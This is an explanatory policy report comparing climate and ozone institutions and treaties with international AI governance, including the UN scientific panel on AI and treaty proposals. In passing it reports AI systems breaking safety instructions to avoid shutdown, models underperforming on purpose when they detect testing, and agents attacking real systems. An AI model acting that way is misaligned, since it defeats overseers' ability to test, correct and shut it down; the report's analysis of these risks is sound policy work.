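The IPCC reached its firmest conclusions slowly. In 1990 it could not yet tell whether people had caused the warming seen so far. In 2001 the panel said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, which in IPCC language means a probability of at least 66%. It raised this to "very likely", or at least 90%, in 2007, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal.

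### The ozone panels and the question of substitutes

Three panels advise the countries that belong to the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and report at least every four years. One studies the ozone layer, and another what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and wildlife. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, judges whether the users of a harmful chemical could manage without it, and at what cost. The IPCC has no real equivalent of this third panel.

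The technology panel works through committees for particular trades, such as refrigeration and firefighting, and many members come from companies that make or use the chemicals. These engineers knew which substitutes worked, and their advice helped governments tighten the treaty from a 50% cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out, which rich countries finished in 1996. Where no good substitute existed yet, as with asthma inhalers, the panel reviewed requests for exemptions. Governments do not negotiate the wording of any of the three panels' reports.

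No international body does this job for AI. The closest substitute for a frontier model is *task-specific* AI, which is built for a single task, such as spotting eye disease in photographs. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that such systems are easier to govern in high-stakes fields and already bring measurable benefits in health and farming. But a task-specific system does only a small part of what people want from a frontier model, whereas a new refrigerant cools food as well as the old one did.

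An AI technology panel could more usefully assess which safeguards developers could adopt now and how much delay each would cause. It would have little evidence to use so far. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that few people measure whether they work. It plans a separate brief on the subject.

### Two assessments of AI

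| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Who asked for it** | Governments at the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | UN General Assembly, August 2025 |
| **Who writes it** | More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| **What governments do** | 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominate an adviser | The General Assembly appoints the members |
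| **Who controls the text** | The experts | The members |
| **Subject** | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |

The second and latest edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out on 3 February 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) covers a session where Bengio described what had changed since the first edition a year earlier. He pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents that work for long periods, hold passwords, use the internet and deal with one another, all of which leaves people with less oversight.

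*Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August, sets the UN panel's mandate. The panel is to synthesise existing research in an annual report, plus thematic briefs when its members think them necessary. These must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe what a rule would do but may not tell governments to pass it. The resolution also excludes military AI, and with it much of the rivalry between states that makes restraint difficult.

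The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The UN Secretary-General picked 40 of more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China have only two each, even though their companies develop almost all the leading models.

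The consensus broke down when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The Inquirer reported that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

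The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and accused the UN of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing the member's links to a state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to focus on helping countries build their own AI capacity. Britain urged the members to publish their working methods.

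### What the UN panel found

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months later. Its overall finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. In more detail, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that:

- The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
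- The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025.
- Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and 118 countries, mainly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.
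- Benefits depend on local conditions. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, and it saved patients' sight because a network of clinics was ready to treat them.

The members also list questions they cannot answer with confidence, including what AI will do to jobs and how much it would help a terrorist group start a pandemic.

At the launch, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable (quoted in Reuters, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). This admission of how little scientists know is important, but it gives governments no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

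### No parts per million

AI has no equivalent of the carbon dioxide concentration that climate scientists track, so the UN panel uses two measures. One is an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines about 40 tests. The other, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, is a model's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert.

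| | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier trend** | 8.1 points a year | Doubled every 6.6 months |
| **Later trend** | 15.3 points a year | Doubled every 4.6 months |
| **When the trend changed** | April 2024 | October 2024 |

The Epoch index and METR's time horizon both show progress speeding up, but they differ on when and by how much. The Epoch index has been rising almost twice as fast as before. METR's time horizon used to grow about 3.5-fold a year and now grows about sixfold. More importantly, neither measures danger, and nobody can calculate how much an extra ten points on the Epoch index adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

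Experts also disagree far more about AI than about climate change. In 2021 the IPCC put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4°C, with a probability of at least 66%. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. But more than a third of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher. A panel can report this spread but cannot narrow it by reading more papers, because the papers differ for the same reasons the experts do.

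### Evidence that developers hold

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that companies largely design the safety tests for their own frontier models, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share.

Oil companies also had private evidence. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on the science. But university and government scientists could study the same atmosphere and reach the same answer without Exxon's help, whereas outsiders cannot study an AI model that its developer keeps to itself.

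Even complete test results could mislead, for reasons besides leaked questions. The best models now score almost full marks on many older tests, so those tests no longer show which model is more capable. The panel also warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and could hide dangerous abilities by doing badly on purpose. An AI test can therefore become less informative as models improve, unlike a temperature record, which becomes more informative with each year of data.

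### Findings that go out of date

The IPCC stopped accepting new research for its 2021 physical science volume in January of that year, and the main findings still stand. But the UN panel's preliminary report began to go out of date within two weeks. On 1 July the panel could cite only laboratory cases of systems breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Ten days later, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face's real systems.

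Test scores may be obsolete within months, but other findings last longer. For years, developers have controlled most of the evidence, and nobody has been able to guarantee that a model will follow instructions. A yearly report is probably frequent enough for these lasting findings, which may also matter more to lawmakers.

The panel's "evidence dilemma" is a reason not to wait for better evidence, and environmental policy supports acting early. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, nine years before the IPCC first called a human cause of warming "likely", and they also agreed to the ozone treaty before they had proof.

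But the argument needs a limit, because anyone could use it to defend almost any restriction on any new technology. Governments could limit it by agreeing in advance which finding would trigger which measure, as with the "tripwires" that the scientists in Venice proposed. They could also begin with rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory incident reporting, because those rules would be worth having even if the danger proved small.

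### Faster reports and better access

The UN panel can respond to new events with thematic briefs. It published the first, on the Hugging Face attack, on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the attack. A later brief covers how countries can build their own AI capacity. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, an entry in a UN innovation library, summarises that brief as saying that countries can benefit from AI in several ways without building frontier models.

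The panel's thematic briefs come out faster than its annual report, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they get less scientific scrutiny. The panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version", and critics soon criticized it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected the established remedy of corporate liability. They also question why the panel chose this case first.

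The criticism is partly unfair, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also blamed poor security, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis. Still, an open round of outside review, like the IPCC's, would have let the critics make their case before publication.

A second response is to update assessments continuously. Bengio's team published two short updates to the International AI Safety Report in late 2025, between its first and second editions. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents. The UN panel also wants people to track how systems behave after release, but there is no common standard for doing this while protecting users' privacy, and developers cannot see what happens to models that people download and run themselves.

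Briefs and updates do not help if companies keep the evidence to themselves. The panel points to medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors check against a common standard. AI assessors would sometimes need access to a model's internals. For example, researchers can train a detector on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest, but they cannot do this for a closed model unless the developer gives them access. The UN General Assembly gave the panel no power to demand such access, so national laws would have to require it or developers would have to grant it. The countries that host the developers are best placed to pass such laws, above all the United States, which voted against the panel.

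### Scientific independence and political legitimacy

The Council on Foreign Relations analysis treats the panel's relationship with governments as the panel's central problem. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He argues that a scientific panel loses credibility if governments interfere too much, but that governments may ignore its findings if they have no part in the work. The IPCC manages this by giving scientists and governments separate tasks.

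The UN's AI panel is much further from governments. Oweke, whose account comes from one side of the talks, says developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a light link through which governments could give administrative guidance, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. States found it easier to agree that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Even so, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

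The ozone treaty's technology panel shows that industry experts can be useful. But those experts mostly advised on whether users could replace a chemical, and companies that sold substitutes had a reason to want the old chemicals gone. By contrast, an AI company employee on the UN panel has to help judge how dangerous the employer's own products are.

Governments also tried to keep the panel at a distance from the UN, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. Oweke writes that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies, although the panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review its findings.

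Funding is another weak point. The resolution invites companies and foundations, as well as states, to give money, provided the gifts are public. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, and reports that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties would give a hostile government an easy reason to dismiss the panel's findings, even if the findings were correct.

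The resolution also leaves open how the panel should reach decisions. At the IPCC, member governments set the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. According to Oweke, the states that negotiated the AI resolution could not agree on detailed rules and settled for a vague text.

Because the panel is independent, it was able to publish within four months, but no government has committed itself to any part of the report. Copying the IPCC's approval meetings might not solve this, because the United States could then block any sentence about the companies it hosts, and the findings could be out of date before the negotiations ended. As a compromise, the scientists could keep control of the text, and each government could be asked to say publicly which findings it accepts and why it rejects the others. The General Assembly can change the panel's terms at its eighty-second session,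 which opens in September 2027.

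## Treaties: what the ozone and climate agreements offer AI

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has almost ended the use of the chemicals that destroy ozone. A climate treaty has been in force since 1994, but greenhouse gas emissions are still rising. Most proposals for an AI treaty borrow from one or the other, so it is important to understand why their results differ so much.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

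The ozone treaty began as a *framework convention*, which sets aims and institutions and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 because they could not agree on cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), the convention obliged members only to cooperate and work towards common measures, but a group of countries that wanted more pressed for talks on a protocol. When British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole in May 1985, negotiators already had a process they could use to respond.

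The protocol followed in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, gases used to put out fires. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) describes the 50% cut as a compromise between the United States, which wanted 95%, and the European Community, which wanted only a freeze.

Officials can check these limits at a few factories and ports, without counting spray cans or refrigerators, because a country's consumption is its production plus its imports minus its exports. Officials also weight each chemical by the damage it does, so 100 tonnes of CFC-11 count as 100 and 100 tonnes of the less harmful CFC-113 count as 80. This weighting lets each country make its cuts wherever they are cheapest.

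The limits were modest at first, but the treaty made them easy to tighten. An early economic evaluation for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) cites Article 6, which requires members to reassess the limits using new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. A two-thirds vote can tighten the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limit binds all members about six months later without fresh ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The treaty now covers nearly 100 chemicals, up from a few CFCs and halons.

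Members also stopped trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and restricted imports of products that contained them. This gave other countries a stronger reason to join as membership grew. Suppose a country gains 10 units by staying outside and using cheap CFCs, but loses 1 unit of trade for every member. Staying out is better by 5 units when there are 5 members, but joining is better by 5 when there are 15. The trade ban therefore turned the decision to join into something like a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice only if enough others cooperate too.

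Poorer countries used few CFCs but expected to need more for refrigeration. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of CFCs. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries about ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund paid the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. According to the Stimson Center, richer countries had paid in $5 billion by November 2023.

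A committee of ten member countries deals with violations. Countries often report their own, and the committee usually responds with help and a grace period, although it also names countries that fall short. In a more serious case, scientists found in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 were rising even though the treaty had banned its production since 2010. Investigators traced much of the gas to illegal production in China, and the Chinese government took action against it.

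Andersen, Rockström and colleagues report in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* that countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances. They cite a 2022 scientific assessment that projects ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world. Because many of the chemicals are also greenhouse gases, the treaty should also prevent 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming by mid-century, compared with a world in which their use had kept growing by at least 3% a year.

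### Why acting alone already paid

Sunstein thinks the United States led the negotiations mainly because Americans stood to gain so much. His evidence includes US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates, which he takes from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. Monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States cuts alone | Countries join the protocol |
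|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to the United States** | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| **Cost to the United States** | – | 21 | 21 |
| **Net benefit** | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| **Ozone loss by 2050** | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| **Ozone loss by 2100** | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these estimates, the United States' benefits would have been 65 times its costs if it had acted alone and 170 times with the treaty. The benefits rest on a forecast that uncontrolled ozone loss would cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. Acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage, since growing emissions elsewhere would have destroyed nearly as much ozone by 2100 (last row), but the delay would still have been worth far more than it cost.

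Sunstein concludes that the Montreal Protocol did not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because the most important country had no reason to cheat. Many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required. An agreement was still useful because European governments had been unwilling to make deep cuts, poorer countries needed payment, and American chemical companies wanted a world market for their new products.

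Ronald Reagan's officials disagreed about strict controls on ozone-depleting chemicals until a study by his Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. But this calculation doesn't fully explain the decision. Americans had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half in the 1970s, before any treaty, because skin cancer frightened them and spray cans were easy to give up. In a comment published with a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objects that Sunstein plays down the differences between ozone and climate, and he doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough for the purpose.

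A similar calculation for AI could also favour acting alone. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at about $4.4 quadrillion. A safety rule that lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 1,000 would be worth $4.4 trillion to the United States. But nobody can estimate how far a given rule would reduce the risk from AI, whereas the EPA could estimate how many cancers each lost percentage point of ozone would cause.

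A rival might also use an American slowdown in AI to catch up, whereas no other country gained a military advantage when Americans stopped using CFCs in spray cans. Even so, the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so it could probably gain some time by acting alone, as it could with ozone.

### Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators followed the same sequence, adopting a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. More than 180 countries signed the convention, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. It contains no binding numerical limits, mainly because the United States resisted them.

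The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrial countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 emissions from 2008 to 2012. China and India had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. According to Sunstein, influential studies at the time suggested that Americans would lose from it even if every other member complied. Those estimates made ratification look like a bad deal, though Sunstein does not endorse them and other economists put the damage from climate change much higher.

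A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. But it could avoid this penalty by leaving the protocol, as Canada did before the first period ended. The countries that had targets and stayed in met them, although Sunstein had expected widespread violations. The collapse of Soviet-era industry and the 2008 financial crisis helped them do so. Emissions still grew quickly in countries without targets.

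Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and is supposed to announce a more ambitious one every five years. Countries must report their progress, and they review the total together, but they have no legal duty to reach their targets. Almost every country joined on these terms. The warming scientists expect by 2100 has since fallen to roughly 3°C, though this is partly because solar and wind power became cheaper. The United States has left twice without penalty. It first left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice.

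| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the limits?** | All members together | All members together, for industrial countries only | Each country for itself |
| **Are they binding?** | Yes | Yes | No, but reporting is |
| **What does an outsider lose?** | Trade in the controlled chemicals | Very little | Very little |

The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement but not from the Montreal Protocol. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The United States ratified this Kigali Amendment in 2022 with votes from both parties. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, a study of the HFC rules, concludes that hostile American policies would probably damage the rules significantly but not fatally.

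Treaties that cover only some countries also suffer from *leakage*, in which the restricted activity moves to a country without limits. A steelmaker facing strict carbon rules in one country, for example, may close its plant there and expand in another. CFC producers worried about this too. Sunstein quotes DuPont, the largest of them, warning that unless as many countries as possible joined, production would move to those that had not.

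AI developers could move as well. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 9.6%. A treaty covers nine of them and cuts the risk from each to 0.1%, which brings the total down to 1.9%. If three of the nine then move to a country outside the treaty and their risk returns to 1% each, the total rises to 4.5%. The incomplete treaty would still do some good, but leakage would erase about a third of its benefit.

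### Few producers, but a different kind of product

AI resembles the ozone problem more than the climate problem in its number of producers. About 15 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals when governments began to worry about the ozone hole, according to one count that the Stimson Center cites. A similarly small number of companies build frontier AI, and the supply of chips is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

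This concentration of computing power would simplify a treaty's membership. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. If an AI treaty required ratification by countries with 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, the United States and China would be enough, but either could block it.

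Governments could count chips the way they count CFCs, by adding production and imports and subtracting exports. But they have no equivalent of the ozone treaty's weights, which reflect how much each chemical damages the ozone layer. The same chips can forecast the weather or train an autonomous hacker, and a count of chips does not distinguish between these uses. Josephine Schwab, who has written about the lessons of climate policy for AI, would like legally binding tests of dangerous capabilities before a developer can release a model, since the ozone treaty gave policymakers specific quantities to act on. She admits that such benchmarks are hard to set when the technology changes so quickly.

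A finished model is also much harder to contain than a chemical, because a thief can make as many copies as storage allows and customs officers can't stop a file from crossing a border. The illegal CFC-11 from China showed up in air samples around the world, but a secret training run leaves no such trace, so a treaty on AI would need some form of inspection, as arms control does.

AI producers also have more to lose than CFC producers did. CFCs were one of DuPont's many products, and not an especially profitable one. Frontier models are almost the entire business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so their position is closer to an oil company's. The chemical companies could also hope to sell their customers substitutes for CFCs, while AI companies don't yet have a safer product that would do the same work.

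### Could safer designs be the substitute?

People disagree about how ready the substitutes for CFCs were in 1987. Sunstein writes that American companies began to support international limits in 1986, apparently because they had made progress on safe substitutes. The essay *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) says DuPont had argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible, and announced workable ones only after governments had signed the protocol. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* says it is almost entirely wrong that alternatives were known and available beforehand, and that the threat of deep cuts made companies develop them.

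These accounts can be reconciled, because chemists had promising substitutes for CFCs before 1987 but companies had little reason to spend money developing them while CFCs were cheap and legal. The treaty created a market for the substitutes. If AI safety is in the same position, governments should not wait for a safe design before setting limits, because the limits would encourage companies to find one.

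The ozone comparison depends on whether the useful part of a product can be separated from the dangerous part. CFCs destroyed ozone because they contained chlorine, and refrigerators can run on HFCs, which contain none. But customers pay for AI that can plan, write software and act without supervision, and those same abilities would make a system hard to control.

Frontier AI has at least three candidate substitutes. The first, task-specific AI, does too little to replace a frontier model. It also would not satisfy a government that wants to be ahead of its rivals, because that government needs better weapons than theirs, whereas someone buying a refrigerator only needs it to be cold.

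Yoshua Bengio has proposed a second candidate, an advanced AI that would answer questions, explain and predict, but would not act or pursue goals of its own. It could be useful in research and might help people check what more autonomous systems are doing. But a sufficiently capable adviser would be easier to turn into an agent than an HFC is to turn back into a CFC, because a programmer could write software that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out its answers.

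The best substitute would be an equally capable general system that its developers had trained and constrained more safely. If it cost 10% more, a treaty could require it, and developers would have the same reason to comply as companies that switched to a slightly more expensive refrigerant. Nobody knows how to build such a system yet. A deadline can speed up work on a method that researchers already understand in outline, but without such a method, the deadline is in effect a ban. Governments might still want a ban, but they should expect far more resistance than the chemical industry put up.

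HFCs also show that a substitute can cause a new problem. They replaced chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, but some of them warm the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide does, tonne for tonne, and governments did not agree to cut them until 2016. Similarly, a limit that covered only the compute used in training would push developers toward improving a model's answers in another way, by letting it compute for longer when it runs.

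Exemptions could also weaken an AI treaty. American strawberry growers and other farmers used an exemption in the ozone treaty to delay the phase-out of methyl bromide, a poisonous gas used to sterilise soil. They argued that a ban would disrupt their markets. Armed forces and intelligence agencies could make a stronger case for exempting their AI systems, which might be among the most dangerous.

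### Making it costly to stay out

Schwab argues that the Paris Agreement failed partly because countries could leave it without penalty. She suggests adding *exit costs* to an AI treaty, such as conditions on access to members' markets or some link to legal liability. A country outside the treaty might then lose the right to buy advanced chips, rent foreign data centres or sell AI services to members.

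Export controls already show that restricting chip sales is feasible, but they also weaken the threat of cutting off countries that refuse to join a treaty. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. A government cannot threaten a rival with a loss the rival has already suffered. It could offer to lift the restrictions in return for joining, but only if it trusted the treaty enough to give up its present advantage. The longer the restrictions last, the more chips China will make for itself, and the less the offer will be worth.

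Trade measures would probably work better on third countries. A small state that hoped to attract developers with lax rules would still need imported chips, because it could not easily make its own. Restricting chip supply is therefore a useful remedy for leakage, as long as the United States, China and the few countries that supply chipmaking equipment agree on the rules.

Members also need a reason not to cheat. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers in a global scheme should gain more from following the rules than from secretly breaking them. If a developer can make 50 by cheating and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than 250 to deter it. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a penalty of just over 100 would be enough.

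This arithmetic assumes that the cheat can still be penalized afterwards. A company that secretly made CFCs earned some money but never became powerful enough to ignore the treaty, whereas a state that secretly built an AI system giving it a decisive advantage might. Trade penalties are therefore better at deterring small, early violations than a final attempt to build such a system, which other members would have to detect and stop before it succeeded.

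Heavy penalties can discourage countries from joining a treaty. The ozone treaty largely avoided this because its trade restrictions also applied to countries that did not join. Kyoto's penalty applied only to members, so staying out was the safest way to avoid it.

### The proposed Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges

The most detailed attempt to apply this kind of treaty to AI is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The proposed convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. Countries would first agree on principles and set up a regular conference of members. They would then negotiate separate protocols, so that an argument about sharing profits, for instance, would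 not hold up an agreement on safety.

A protocol on safety would come early. It would sort AI systems into four tiers by the danger they pose to the whole world.

| Risk to global public safety | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| **Negligible** | No common international rules |
| **Manageable** | A licence, under common standards for safety tests and security |
| **Tolerable** | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
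| **Unacceptable** | No development anywhere until adequate safeguards exist |

A political council would set the thresholds, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory would run the most powerful permitted systems, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. A core group of countries could start first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the protocol to apply everywhere eventually, because one country outside it could endanger the rest.

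The tiers would let the treaty adapt. If AI improved slowly and safety research went well, few systems would need more than a licence. If AI improved quickly and nobody knew how to control it, many of the best systems would move to the joint laboratory, and even that laboratory would not build the most powerful ones. The ozone treaty is less flexible in this respect, since its rules for a chemical have almost always become stricter.

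The proposal depends heavily on estimates of risk. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base decisions on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. They mention nuclear power as a possible guide to how much risk society will accept. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. More than a third of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the overall chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher. If regulators combined cautious estimates with a standard like the nuclear one, they might have to stop most new frontier systems. That may be the right decision, but the governments that host the developers would foresee it and might not sign.

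The joint laboratory has no counterpart in the ozone treaty. DuPont and its competitors developed their substitutes separately and sold them for profit. The laboratory would require the United States and China to share the technology that each most wants to have first. The licensing tier is much closer to existing practice, so a first protocol could reasonably start with it.

### Summits, a UN dialogue and a White House pledge

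Members of the climate convention meet every year at a conference of the parties, or COP. The nearest equivalent for AI is the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks and to link their national AI safety institutes. Later summits took place in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

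AI summits resemble climate COPs mostly in format. A COP is held under a treaty, with permanent members and reporting duties that continue whoever hosts the meeting. Each AI summit depends much more on its host. The first was called a "safety" summit, but the one in Paris was about "action" and the one in New Delhi about "impact". The United States and Britain both signed the first summit's Bletchley Declaration but refused to sign the Paris one.

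The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI also created a more permanent forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a first meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and another in New York in 2027. It is open to every member state, including the many that have had little part in earlier talks, and it can discuss the panel's findings. But its chairs issue a summary instead of binding decisions, and it does not cover military AI. In these respects it is more like the early workshops on ozone than like a COP.

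Those workshops were useful, however. According to the Stimson Center, informal meetings that included industry representatives helped prepare the ground for the Montreal Protocol, as did the UNEP head's private talks with reluctant delegates. Discussion alone can produce progress if governments already have some interest in an agreement.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that better summits will not overcome countries' differences over AI. They argue that the United States sees little reason to accept international limits on its companies because it can regulate them itself if it wants to. China cannot accept outside inspectors with access to confidential models and training methods. Many other countries, they say, worry more about getting access to AI than about restricting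 it.

The US government has turned to voluntary company pledges. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among the accord's commitments. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds protections against AI systems gaining unauthorised access, and reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

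Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Like the Paris Agreement, the Accord relies on promises and outside scrutiny, with no penalty for breaking a promise. But nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, while the Accord covers six companies from one country and leaves out their Chinese competitors. Anyone can also compare a numerical Paris target with measured emissions, whereas a company can meet a commitment to hire an auditor without making its models any safer.

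The Accord could still lead to something stronger. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering making it binding. American ozone policy developed in a similar way. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1983 it began asking other countries to do the same. American companies objected to international limits at first, but domestic rules had left them with less to lose from such limits, and they began to change their minds in 1986. If binding rules made American AI companies pay for audits and safety teams, they too might come to accept a treaty.

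### Whether a treaty could come in time

The obvious objection to a framework convention is that it takes too long. The ozone negotiations were unusually quick, yet 30 months passed between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and the protocol took effect 15 months after that. In climate policy, 16 years passed between the framework convention and the first year of Kyoto's binding targets. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has recently been doubling every few months, so a treaty on either timetable would apply to much more capable systems than its negotiators had in mind.

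A framework can also substitute for action. Governments can sign a list of principles and say they are dealing with the problem while they put off the expensive decisions, as many did after the 1992 climate convention.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that reaching agreement in time would be extremely hard. They propose that all countries quickly agree on broad aims while the most important countries negotiate a safety protocol in parallel. The three decades of climate talks are a poor guide to how long this must take, because emissions come from almost every part of every economy, whereas a first AI protocol could cover a few developers and their chip suppliers.

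The ozone treaty's rule on adjustments would help keep an AI treaty up to date. Negotiators could put the general duties in the main text and the technical limits, such as the amount of compute or the test results that trigger an inspection, in an annex that members could change by a vote. This would avoid years of ratification every time the technology changed, though the United States and China might insist on a veto, which would make the procedure slow again.

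Wilkinson and colleagues, by contrast, expect a serious agreement only after a crisis, so they want governments to draft treaties and agree on red lines now, for use when the politics change. They also recommend direct lines of communication between rivals, tools for shutting systems down, and safety institutes with the authority to respond. Their case studies include the 2008 financial crisis, after which governments strengthened the rules for banks, and the COVID-19 pandemic, when the response was disjointed. They find that governments respond better when they can use existing institutions and expertise.

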